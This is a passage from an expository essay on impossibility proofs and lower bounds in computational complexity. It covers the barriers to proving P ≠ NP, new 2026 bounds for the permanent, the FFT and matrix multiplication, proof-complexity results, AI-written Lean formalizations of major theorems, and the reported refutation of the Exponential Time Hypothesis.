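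Razborov and Rudich noticed that most of these proofs follow a pattern. Each proof uses a property that no function with a small circuit of the relevant kind can have. In the example above, the property is roughly that the function still depends on the remaining inputs after most have been fixed. A sizeable share of all functions have the property, and an algorithm can check for it reasonably quickly, given the function's complete table of values. They called proofs of this kind natural.

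For unrestricted circuits, such a property could be used to break codes. Cryptographers use pseudorandom functions, which have small circuits containing a secret key. Their outputs should be indistinguishable from coin tosses to anyone without the key. A pseudorandom function would lack the property because it has a small circuit, while a truly random function would have a fair chance of having it. Someone without the key could therefore tell the two apart by checking for the property.

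If there are pseudorandom functions that withstand an attacker with time to examine their whole table of values, no natural proof can show that a problem needs more than polynomially many gates. Such a proof would also give a fast way to do something that cryptographers believe is hard.

The barrier is conditional, because nobody has proved that such functions exist. Proving that they do would also prove P ≠ NP, so the barrier rests on an assumption at least as strong as the theorem it obstructs. The 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026 does not refute this assumption, because it takes far longer than the attacks in question.

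A proof can also avoid the barrier by using a property that very few functions have. Diagonal arguments do this, because they build one function that no algorithm on a list computes. But relativization restricts diagonal arguments, so a proof of P ≠ NP that uses them has to combine them with something that depends on the details of computation.

### The third barrier: algebrization

Around 1990, theorists found a promising candidate. They translated logical formulas into polynomials, replacing "not x" with 1 − x and "x and y" with xy. The formula "x and not y" becomes x(1 − y), which gives the right answer for all four combinations of 0 (false) and 1 (true). But the polynomial also has values for other numbers. For x = 3 and y = 5, it equals −12.

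These extra values have no meaning in logic, but they help to detect mistakes. Two different polynomials in one variable of degree d agree at at most d points. Testing a false claim about a polynomial at a random point from a set of many more than d points will therefore almost always reveal that the claim is false.

Adi Shamir used this idea to prove that a polynomial-time checker who questions an all-powerful but untrustworthy prover can verify the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The theorem fails with some oracles, so the relativization barrier does not apply to its proof. The proof does not carry over to oracles because an oracle only gives answers and has no formula to translate.

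In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that this technique is not enough either. They extended the oracle to a polynomial too, which machines could query at points other than 0 and 1. Shamir's theorem and similar results still hold with such oracles, but the answer to P versus NP still depends on which oracle is chosen. A proof that uses only diagonal arguments and this translation into polynomials therefore cannot settle P versus NP.

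None of the barriers shows that P versus NP cannot be settled, or even that a proof must be long. In 2010 Williams got past all three barriers to prove a more modest result. He found an algorithm that analyses certain shallow circuits slightly faster than trying every input, and combined it with a diagonal argument to show that these circuits cannot solve some problems. But the circuits are restricted, and the problems belong to a class much larger than NP.

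### The permanent

In November 2026 a diagonal argument helped to solve a problem that theorists had regarded for almost fifty years as practice for P versus NP. The problem concerns two ways of calculating a number from a square grid of numbers. For the grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, both use all the products that take one entry from each row and column. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant subtracts half of them and adds the rest.

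The minus signs make the determinant much easier to compute than the permanent. For a grid with n rows, the school method of eliminating variables computes the determinant in about n³ operations, but the best known methods for the permanent take about 2<sup>n</sup>. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent.

As recently as August 2026, the best lower bound for such circuits was of order n² log log n, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* records. This is hardly more than the n² entries of the grid. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of Valiant's conjecture. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's bound, which is stronger, as

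$$2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$$

where Ω hides a constant factor in the exponent. If that constant were 1, the bound would be n² for n = 256 and n<sup>10</sup> for n = 2<sup>1000</sup>. It eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, but stays far below 2<sup>n</sup>.

Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that both proofs seem to compress computations in a complicated way and then finish with a diagonal argument. The diagonal argument should be what gets them past the natural proofs barrier.

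The theorem does not imply P ≠ NP, because it covers only circuits that add and multiply, and these must produce the permanent as a formula that is correct for all numbers. An ordinary algorithm can also inspect the digits of the entries and use shortcuts that work only for whole numbers.

Experts disagree about how much closer P versus NP now is to being solved. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent after the October refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about 3-SAT, then raised it to 96 after the new proofs. A day later he wrote that he felt a proof was not far off. Earlier that month, Fortnow had argued in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the problem needs new techniques that AI will not find on its own. In December, Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) still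 advised readers not to expect a solution soon. The proofs about the permanent are some evidence for Aaronson's view, because they took an old method further than most people expected. Fortnow also said he had given up predicting what AI will prove next.

### Sixty years of the fast Fourier transform

A discrete Fourier transform converts n samples of a signal into n numbers that describe its frequencies. Calculating each of these numbers separately takes about n² operations in total. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, which splits the samples into those at even and odd positions, transforms each half in the same way, and combines the results. This takes about n log n operations. For a million samples, that is roughly 20 million operations instead of a trillion.

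For decades nobody improved on n log n by more than a constant factor, and many people thought it was the best possible. Partial proofs supported this view. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern considered linear circuits, in which each gate multiplies two available values by constants and adds the results. He proved that such a circuit needs at least (n/2) log₂ n gates if no constant is larger than 1 in absolute value.

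His proof, like Wantzel's, tracks a quantity that each step can change only in a limited way. Every value in the circuit is a combination of the n samples, so it corresponds to a row of n coefficients. The tracked quantity is the size of the largest determinant that any n of these rows can form, which starts at 1. Each new gate adds a row that combines two old ones with constants of at most 1, and this can at most double the largest determinant. The Fourier transform has a determinant of size n<sup>n/2</sup>, so the circuit needs at least log₂(n<sup>n/2</sup>) = (n/2) log₂ n gates.

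But if a gate may use the constant 1,000,000, it can multiply the determinant by a million in one step, and the argument fails. Other lower bounds relied on other restrictions. For circuits with arbitrary constants, nobody had proved that any explicit calculation of this kind needs more than a constant multiple of n gates.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that takes about n(log n)<sup>1−ε</sup> steps, with ε = 10<sup>−13</sup>. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, called the result amazing, because n log n had seemed to be the limit, as it provably is for sorting by comparisons. He also wrote that it had no practical value for now. For a million samples, the algorithm would save much less than one operation out of 20 million, even with no overhead. But Cook suspected that larger improvements might follow.

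The proven lower bound rose within seven weeks. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, describes a second OpenAI paper, dated 24 November, which proved that linear circuits need at least on the order of n√log n gates, whatever constants they use. The paper also gave circuits with about n(log n)<sup>1/2+ε</sup> gates for any ε above 0, so the question is settled except for a small factor of about (log n)<sup>ε</sup>.

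The new circuits process many signals together. A polynomial of low degree gives almost all of the results correctly, and a further calculation corrects the few errors, whose positions are known in advance. For the lower bound, OpenAI's model proved that any small circuit would lead to a matrix that is the sum of two others, one whose rows are all combinations of a few rows and one that is mostly zeros. The Fourier transform does not fit this description unless the circuit has at least about n√log n gates.

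Maier expects little to change in practice. For a million samples, even a perfect version could be only about 4.5 times faster (the square root of 20), and the circuits do not account for the work of moving data and handling awkward constants. The lower bound applies only to linear circuits, so it does not rule out a faster method that manipulates the samples in some other way.

The long failure to beat n log n was a null result, and weaker evidence than it seemed that no faster method exists. Engineers were looking for practical savings and would never have noticed an improvement as small as the one from October. Theorists who looked for any improvement may have lacked the right idea. Morgenstern's theorem still holds, but it rules out only faster circuits with small constants.

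### Multiplying numbers and matrices

Multiplication of whole numbers has a similar history. After Karatsuba refuted Kolmogorov's conjecture, Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured in 1971 that no method can multiply two n-digit numbers in fewer than about n log n steps. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found an algorithm that achieves this limit, and in October 2026 OpenAI published one that needs slightly fewer steps. The commentator Zvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, relays a summary from an online thread that calls it probably the most shocking result, and adds that very few people would have predicted that the n log n limit could be broken.

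The November paper on Fourier transforms also establishes, to the same precision, how many operations it takes to multiply polynomials. The result does not extend to whole numbers, because a computer can work with their digits in ways that linear circuits do not allow.

Experts made the opposite mistake with matrices. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which are square grids of numbers, takes about n³ operations by the usual method. In 1969, Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices using seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to larger blocks lowers the exponent from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81. Other methods had lowered it to about 2.37 by 2024. The exponent cannot be below 2 because the result has n² entries, and many people believed that 2 was the true value.

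OpenAI's October release lowered the exponent to 9/4, and its preprint of 24 November proved that no circuit using the four arithmetic operations can do better if it must give exact results for all entries. Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the proof starts from a network that sorts a list and compares neighbours to find repeats. An exponent below 9/4 would make it possible to compress many such networks into one. Zamir and Williams found the record for circuits in this preprint.

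Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues often told him they were extremely confident that the exponent was 2, although he saw no strong argument either way. Decades of improvement had not shown that the exponent would reach 2, just as decades without improvement had not shown that n log n was the limit for the Fourier transform. Aaronson was most surprised that anyone could prove a bound above 2 at all, since he had never expected that to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

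## How long proofs of non-existence become

A lower bound shows the least work needed to find an answer. Checking an answer can be much easier, especially if the answer is positive. For a 3-SAT problem with a thousand variables, a solution is a certificate of only a thousand values. When there is no solution, no known kind of certificate is short in every case.

### NP and coNP

coNP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "no" answer has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. In NP, it is the "yes" answers that have such certificates. If every "no" answer to a 3-SAT problem had one, so would every "no" answer to any other problem in NP, because all these problems reduce to 3-SAT. NP and coNP would then be the same class. Most researchers believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

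A proof that NP and coNP differ would also show that P ≠ NP. If P and NP were equal, a checker could solve any NP problem without a certificate, so NP and coNP would be equal too. But NP and coNP might still be equal even if P ≠ NP, because short proofs might always exist but be too hard to find.

A complete record of a correct algorithm's run is also a certificate, though usually a long one. The 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026 therefore guaranteed shorter certificates for unsolvable lists of conditions than any known before, but their length still grows faster than any fixed power of n.

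In 1979 Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow restated the question in terms of proofs. As Krajíček (2019) explains in *The Cook-Reckhow definition*, they counted any polynomial-time checking procedure as a proof system if it accepts some proof for every unsolvable list and none for a solvable one. NP equals coNP exactly when some proof system has polynomial-length proofs for all unsolvable lists. The definition covers the axioms of set theory, in which mathematicians can express nearly all their arguments. So if NP and coNP differ, some unsolvable lists have only very long proofs, whichever axioms mathematicians adopt.

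### Too many pigeons

Researchers have proved that some proof systems need very long proofs for some statements. The best-known example is resolution, which many automatic theorem provers use. Its single rule derives "C or D" from "C or x" and "D or not x", where C and D are the remaining parts of the two conditions. A proof that a list of conditions is unsolvable ends with an empty condition, which nothing can satisfy.

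Suppose two pigeons must fit in a hole that holds only one. Let a mean that the first pigeon is in the hole and b that the second is. The conditions are "a", "b" and "not a or not b". Combining the first with the third gives "not b", and combining that with "b" gives a contradiction, so the three conditions cannot all be true.

The pigeonhole principle is that n + 1 pigeons cannot fit into n holes without sharing. Expressing this as a logical formula for 11 pigeons and 10 holes takes 110 variables, one for each pair of pigeon and hole. Eleven conditions require each pigeon to have a hole, and 550 forbid two pigeons from sharing one. A proof by resolution can work through the possibilities in roughly 2<sup>n</sup> steps. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that every resolution proof needs at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps, for some fixed c above 0. In *P ≠ NP, Propositional Proof Complexity, and Resolution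 Lower Bounds*, Raz describes this result as showing that the trivial proof is almost the best possible.

People find the principle obvious because they can count, but counting is hard to express in resolution. Each line of a resolution proof is a single "or" statement. Without extra variables, expressing that at most 50 of 100 variables are true takes a separate statement to rule out each set of 51, and there are about 10<sup>29</sup> such sets.

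Cook and Reckhow found a short proof in a stronger system called Extended Frege, which is ordinary textbook logic plus abbreviations. Suppose that n + 1 pigeons did fit into n holes. We remove the last pigeon and the last hole, and if another pigeon was in that hole, we move it to the hole the last pigeon left. Now n pigeons fit into n − 1 holes. Repeating this eventually puts two pigeons into one hole, which is a contradiction. In the formal proof, a new variable abbreviates "pigeon i is in hole j, or pigeon i is in the last hole and the last pigeon is in hole j". The full proof needs 330 such variables for 11 pigeons and about 333,000 for 101 pigeons. Samuel Buss later showed that textbook logic also has proofs of polynomial length without abbreviations, using formulas that express counting.

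The damaged chessboard contains a pigeonhole problem, since 32 squares of one colour each need a partner among 30 of the other. In 2001 Stefan Dantchev and Søren Riis proved that resolution needs exponentially long proofs as boards of this kind get larger. McCarthy's guess that the puzzle would be hard for theorem-proving programs was therefore right for programs that use only resolution.

Raz reports that resolution also has no short proofs of certain versions of P ≠ NP, written as statements about circuits of a given size. He concedes that this reveals little about P versus NP itself, because mathematicians are not limited to resolution. Much less is known about stronger systems. Krajíček wrote in 2019 that nobody could rule out that textbook logic has short proofs for every unsolvable list, although most researchers thought this unlikely.

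### Two hundred terabytes

Even in a strong system, the shortest known proof can be enormous. A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple has only one colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016) that such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

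They used one variable for the colour of each number and two conditions for each triple: at least one of its numbers must be red, and at least one must be blue. A program divided the problem into a million cases by fixing the colours of selected numbers, then divided each case again. Another program showed that none of the resulting cases has a solution. The computation took about 35,000 processor hours, or two days on 800 processors.

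The whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue so that no three of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c². Such a colouring takes one bit per number, less than a kilobyte in total, and a computer can check it in a second. The proof that no such colouring exists up to 7,825 takes up almost 200 terabytes, about 200 billion times as much. Compression only reduced the proof to 14 terabytes, so Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte record of how they had divided the cases. Anyone can use this record to reconstruct the proof in about 13,000 processor hours and check it in another 16,000.

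Still, the proof is tiny compared with the 2<sup>7825</sup> possible colourings, a number with 2,356 digits, because each step excludes a vast number of them at once. The last step even fits on a line. In every valid colouring up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 have one colour, and 625 and 7,800 have the other. But

$$5180^2+5865^2=625^2+7800^2=7825^2$$

so 7,825 cannot have either colour. The hard part is showing that the four numbers have these colours in every valid colouring.

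A proof much shorter than 200 terabytes may exist. Haken's theorem does not explain the length, because it applies to resolution without abbreviations, and the proof format used here is about as powerful as resolution with them. Better rules for choosing the cases had already cut the estimated computing time from 300,000 hours to 35,000. Heule and colleagues leave open whether there is a proof that people could read.

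### Fermat's equation and the missing groups

Around 1637, Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a large prize announced in 1908 attracted 621 incorrect proofs in its first year.

Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, but two months later a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles needed a year and the help of Richard Taylor to repair it, and the 129-page proof appeared in 1995. Like Carnot, he argued from the consequences of having the forbidden thing. It is enough to consider exponents that are prime numbers p of at least 5, since earlier mathematicians had settled 3 and 4. Gerhard Frey had suggested looking at the curve

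$$y^2=x(x-a^p)(x+b^p)$$

which would exist if aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ had a solution. Ken Ribet proved in 1986 that this curve could not be modular, which roughly means that it could not correspond to any of a family of highly symmetrical functions. Wiles proved that every curve of a type that includes this one is modular. The curve therefore cannot exist, and neither can the solution.

The proof of the classification of finite simple groups is longer still. A group is a collection of transformations in which any two can be combined and each can be undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are of whole numbers. The theorem is that there are 18 infinite families of finite simple groups, 26 exceptions called sporadic groups, and no others.

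Finding more sporadic groups could never show that the list of them was complete. Émile Mathieu discovered five in the 1860s and 1870s, and nobody found another for almost a century. Zvonimir Janko found the sixth in 1965, and twenty others followed, so a mathematician in 1960 who took the long null result as evidence that there were no more would have been wrong. The largest, the Monster, has about 8 × 10<sup>53</sup> elements.

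To prove the list complete, mathematicians supposed that some simple group was missing and considered the smallest such group. The simple building blocks of its smaller parts would then all be on the list, which limits how the group can be put together. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that every simple group outside the most basic family has an even number of elements. Such a group therefore contains a transformation that undoes itself when repeated. Mathematicians could identify the group by studying which other transformations commute with that one (give the same result in either order), but there were a great many cases.

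The complete proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about a hundred people, although Scientific American mentions a lower estimate of 10,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was finished, but one case was still missing. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with more than 1,200 pages. Hardly anyone could check the whole argument, so acceptance also depended on trust and consensus. *Big mathematics*, by Remmert and Waldecker, includes both among the themes of the proof's history.

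### Handing the checking to a machine

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions and proofs precisely enough that a computer can check every step. Translating a long proof into Lean used to take years. A participant in a Lean community discussion (2024) thought it hopeless to ask humans to translate the classification but suggested the task as a standard challenge for AI.

On 4 September 2026, Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents running a Claude model wrote its 13 million lines, including 29,500 intermediate theorems, in 11 days. People occasionally suggested priorities, but according to Anthropic they wrote no mathematics and no Lean apart from the one-line statement of the theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second attempt, in which a thousand agents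 finished in 28.7 hours with a proof one seventh as long. Those agents had a head start, with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 proved lemmas from the first attempt.

*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company Axiom Math used dozens of agents to formalize the classification in 24 days. The result has 43.1 million lines. The agents found many errors in the published articles. Most were misprints, wrong table entries or forgotten conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were more notable. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that helps show that the list is complete. Its 1986 proof relied on a claim to which Axiom found counterexamples, as Cook explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026). This gap had survived for forty years. Axiom supplied a new proof of the theorem, so the classification stands.

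The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one (Computational Complexity, 2026). For the classification, Axiom's agents wrote about 2,900 lines of Lean per printed page. For Fermat's theorem, the first attempt took about 100,000 lines per page of Wiles's article. The difference is partly misleading, because Wiles could cite earlier work that nobody had yet translated into Lean, and the agents had to prove that work too.

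A checked proof is only as reliable as the checker. Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, is small, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in all of them. But some users let proofs rely on other parts of Lean as well. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug outside the kernel that made Lean produce two contradictory results about the same piece of text. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the company could "prove" Fermat's theorem in a few lines. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days. Lean can list the assumptions a proof uses, and the list for this one would have shown an extra assumption, trust in the compiler. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

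Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Anthropic used a program to confirm that its version of Fermat's theorem matches the one in Lean's main library. That is easy for a statement about whole numbers, but harder for one that depends on hundreds of definitions. A computer check also can't settle the dispute over OpenAI's AI-written proof about the equations behind particle physics. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, accepts that the proof shows something exists in a weak sense, but argues that the official prize problem explicitly excludes that sense.

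### Proofs that nobody has read

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. The hypothesis is another negative claim, that a certain function has no zeros away from a particular line except some well-understood ones. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for any human to read. The organisation that develops Lean ran its checker on the proof and declared "full confidence" in the result.

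Such a proof gives researchers certainty, so they can stop looking for counterexamples and use the theorem in other proofs. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to translate Fermat's theorem into Lean by hand, told Anthropic that proofs written by AI are now robust enough to build on. He also expects the method to remove errors from the existing literature and reduce referees' work. But The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he thinks the Fermat result taught people nothing about mathematics. They already knew that the theorem was true, and they knew why from Wiles's proof.

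When AI finds a new proof, it may come without an explanation that people can understand. OpenAI published a Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow along with an article, but Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the two do not match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean proof is a correct solution. Mathematicians who study the article are therefore learning a different argument from the one the computer checked. Anthropic says that a formal proof should not replace such an explanation.

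An explanation may still come later, because a formal proof contains every step. Within hours of the release of the Lean code for the particle physics proof, several groups had AI agents writing explanations of it. These explanations may not give people an idea they can reuse, since a proof by billions of cases may not contain one.

Anyone who understands the colour argument in the domino proof can apply it at once to boards of other sizes. The 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples, by contrast, does not show whether the colouring also becomes impossible at some point with three colours. Heule and colleagues call this proof "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view. They conjecture that the colouring eventually becomes impossible for any number of colours. But they consider it conceivable that each number of colours has only its own gigantic proof, and that these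 proofs grow so fast that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove the general statement.

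## Impossibility that rests on an unproved assumption

The best lower bounds for general circuits are still barely larger than the input size, so nobody can prove that a timetabling or routing problem takes exponential time. But researchers can often prove the weaker claim that the problem is hard if a better-known problem is hard. Such a conditional result depends on an unproved hypothesis. In October 2026, the hypothesis behind hundreds of these results turned out to be false.

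### How hardness passes from one problem to another

Most reductions start from 3-SAT, a problem with m conditions that each involve at most three of n variables. One standard reduction turns it into the problem of deciding whether a network contains m points with no line joining any two of them.

For each condition, we draw one point for each way of meeting it and join these points to each other. The condition "a is true, or b is false, or c is true" becomes a triangle with the points "a true", "b false" and "c true". We then draw a line between any two points that contradict each other, such as "a true" and "a false". If there are m conditions, any m points with no lines between them must include exactly one from each condition. These points don't contradict each other, so they give values that meet every condition. Conversely, any solution to the 3-SAT problem makes at least one point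 true for each condition, and choosing one such point per condition gives m points with no lines between them.

The network has at most 3m points, so an algorithm that solved the network problem for N points in 2<sup>N/100</sup> steps would solve 3-SAT in about 2<sup>0.03m</sup> steps. If 3-SAT takes longer than that, no such network algorithm exists.

However, a list with only 100 variables can have more than a million different conditions, and 2<sup>0.03m</sup> is then far more than the 2<sup>100</sup> steps it takes to try every choice of values. Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Francis Zane solved this problem with a method called sparsification. For any ε above 0, it splits a list into at most 2<sup>εn</sup> shorter lists, each with at most a fixed multiple of n conditions. The original list has a solution exactly when at least one of the shorter ones does, so researchers can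 usually assume m is proportional to n.

Researchers still need a hypothesis about how long 3-SAT takes. If P and NP differ, neither 3-SAT nor the network problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. But an algorithm that takes 2<sup>√N</sup> steps could still exist. For 400 points, that is about a million steps, while 2<sup>N</sup> is a number with 121 digits. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Paturi therefore proposed a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It states that, for some constant ε above 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in O(2<sup>εn</sup>) steps. The fastest algorithm known before October 2026 takes about 1.307<sup>n</sup> steps, or 2<sup>0.386n</sup>. Under ETH, researchers might lower the 0.386 further, but not to arbitrarily small values.

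With this hypothesis, the reduction rules out every algorithm for the network problem whose running time is 2<sup>o(N)</sup>, where o(N) is any function that grows more slowly than N. A reduction that enlarges the problem more gives a weaker result. For example, if the network must lie flat on paper without crossing lines, the reduction has to replace each crossing with extra points. There can be about s² crossings, where s is the number of variables plus the number of conditions, so N is about s² and ETH excludes only algorithms whose exponent grows more slowly than √N. We cannot expect a stronger result, because algorithms with an exponent proportional to √N exist for flat networks.

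### Edit distance and the moral hazard debate

ETH is too coarse to settle whether an algorithm that takes n² steps could be improved to n<sup>1.9</sup>. For such questions about problems that already have polynomial-time algorithms, researchers use the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which concerns k-SAT, where each condition may involve up to k variables. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) states SETH as the claim that for every ε above 0 there is a k such that k-SAT requires time 2<sup>(1−ε)n</sup>. Trying every choice of values would then be almost the best possible method when the conditions are long enough.

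The best-known result based on SETH concerns edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. The distance between "newt" and "next" is 1. Biologists compare DNA sequences in a similar way. The textbook method fills in a table with a row for each letter of one text and a column for each letter of the other, which takes about n² steps for two texts of n letters. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved that if SETH is true, no algorithm can compute edit distance in n<sup>2−δ</sup> steps for any δ above 0.

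The link to k-SAT uses another problem, Orthogonal Vectors. The reduction divides the n variables into two halves and lists all 2<sup>n/2</sup> choices of values for each half. Next to each choice, it records the conditions that the choice fails to meet by itself. The k-SAT problem has a solution exactly when some choice from the first list and some choice from the second have no unmet condition in common. Checking all pairs takes about M² = 2<sup>n</sup> steps, where M is the length of each list. A method that finds such a pair in M<sup>1.9</sup> steps would solve k-SAT in about 2<sup>0.95n</sup> steps for every k, so SETH would be false. Backurs and Indyk encoded the two lists as two long texts whose edit distance is smaller if such a pair exists.

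The Boston Globe reported the theorem under the headline "For 40 Years, Computer Scientists Looked for a Solution that Doesn't Exist". In an editorial, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi complained of "a moral hazard of complexity-theoretic assumptions". (In insurance, moral hazard is the temptation to take risks when someone else bears the cost.) He criticized the use of SETH and the paper's title, *Edit Distance Cannot Be Computed in Strongly Subquadratic Time (unless SETH is false)*.

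Piotr Indyk replied that the headline was poor and that the article mentioned the condition only at the end, whereas he and Backurs had stated it in the title, the abstract, the introduction and the main text. He guessed that SETH was true, as did most people he had asked, but he acknowledged that others disagreed. He also wanted researchers to look for weaker assumptions. He said the work had practical benefits, because failed attempts to prove that some problems were hard had led to better algorithms for them.

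The guess was wrong, but Indyk's defence of the title holds up well, because readers who noticed the words in brackets knew what the result depended on. Vardi had a better case against the hypothesis, whose main support was that nobody had found a faster algorithm. The same kind of evidence had misled people about the Fourier transform.

### The refutation of October 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each announced on 26 October 2026 that one of its models had refuted ETH. According to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, both models found their proofs on 16 October, and both companies checked them in Lean. OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly slower running time than its paper does, but Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that this is enough to refute ETH.

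For every fixed k, both algorithms count the solutions of a k-SAT problem with n variables in

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, where O hides a constant factor. The exponent is a shrinking fraction of n, so it eventually falls below εn for every ε above 0. It shrinks very slowly, though. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms natural, the exponent would be about 0.71n for a million variables and 0.36n for 10<sup>100</sup>. The result also refutes SETH, because it holds for every fixed k.

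Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain the idea behind one of OpenAI's methods, which is almost as fast as the bound above. With three switches a, b and c, and two rules, "a or b is on" and "b or c is on", five of the eight settings obey both rules. If the rules had no switch in common, we could count the good settings for each rule separately and multiply the counts. For 100 switches that fall into two separate groups of 50, this means trying 2 × 2<sup>50</sup> settings instead of 2<sup>100</sup>. Here, however, we can't simply multiply the counts because both rules involve b.

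The algorithm gradually replaces b in the second rule with c. As in Shamir's proof, it first turns the rules into polynomials, with 1 for on and 0 for off, so "x or y is on" becomes x + y − xy. In the second rule, it then replaces b with the mixture (1 − T)b + Tc, where T is an adjustable number. Multiplying the two polynomials and summing over all eight settings gives 5 − 2T.

At T = 0 the rules are the original ones, so the total is the correct count, 5. At T = 1 the second rule involves only c, so the two rules can be counted separately. Three of the four settings of a and b satisfy the first rule, and one of the two settings of c satisfies the second, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. If the algorithm also finds that the total changes by −2 for each unit of T, it can work backwards from 3 to get 5 without counting the solutions of the original puzzle.

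For larger puzzles, the total is a more complicated polynomial in T. The algorithm calculates its value and rates of change at several values of T where the puzzle nearly splits, then uses them to work out the value at T = 0. The rates of change take the most computation because they again involve switches from different groups. In a tangled puzzle, no value of T removes every link between the groups. The remaining links depend only on summaries, such as how many switches in a group are on, and the algorithm goes through every combination of these. The hard part of the proof is keeping the groups and the numbers of summaries and rates of change small enough.

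Anthropic's algorithm divides the problem into many small tables that share bits. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes how it merges groups of tables and then merges the resulting tables in the same way. Each extra level of merging squares the number of tables the algorithm can handle, which doubles the number of digits in that number, and reduces the exponent per shared bit by a factor of about √2. Two extra levels therefore quadruple the number of digits and halve the exponent, which produces the √log n in the running time.

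Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are organizing an independent review. In an AFP interview published by The Standard, Paturi said that he was surprised, but that the research built around ETH would not simply disappear. Williams had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years and felt vindicated. Impagliazzo was "less cheerful" and would have preferred the discovery to come from a human who could explain their thinking. The three also wrote that nobody should take their participation as certification, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Because Lean proofs are available, the review matters more for providing the explanation Impagliazzo wanted than for establishing that the result is correct.

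### When the new algorithms would pay off

Impagliazzo expects no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside his field, and calculations by Dias and Lima support this. OpenAI's paper does not state the constant hidden in its running time, so they calculated the effect of different possible constants. If the constant is 2, the general bound is better than trying every choice of values only for more than 10<sup>32</sup> variables. If it is 3, the threshold is about 10<sup>126</sup> variables, far more than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe.

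They then traced the constants through OpenAI's proof for lists with a limited number of conditions per variable. The guaranteed running time is shorter than the time needed to try every possibility only when the total number of variables and conditions has more than a billion binary digits, which makes the list too long for any computer to store.

An algorithm can run faster than its guarantee, but that seems unlikely to help here. Majdoddin cites Stefan Szeider's calculation that the main algorithm in OpenAI's paper tries every possibility if there are fewer than about 2<sup>10,900,000,000</sup> variables.

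Anthropic's algorithm does better, though still not at any practical size. For lists with as many conditions as variables, Majdoddin first calculated that its guarantee overtakes those of the best older algorithms at about 2<sup>33,858</sup> conditions, then lowered this to 2<sup>420</sup> by improving the method. For 3-SAT in general, the improved estimate is still 2<sup>8,600,000,000</sup> variables. Better constants alone will not make the algorithm practical for general 3-SAT, because Majdoddin also proved that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can gain anything there below about 2<sup>6000</sup> variables.

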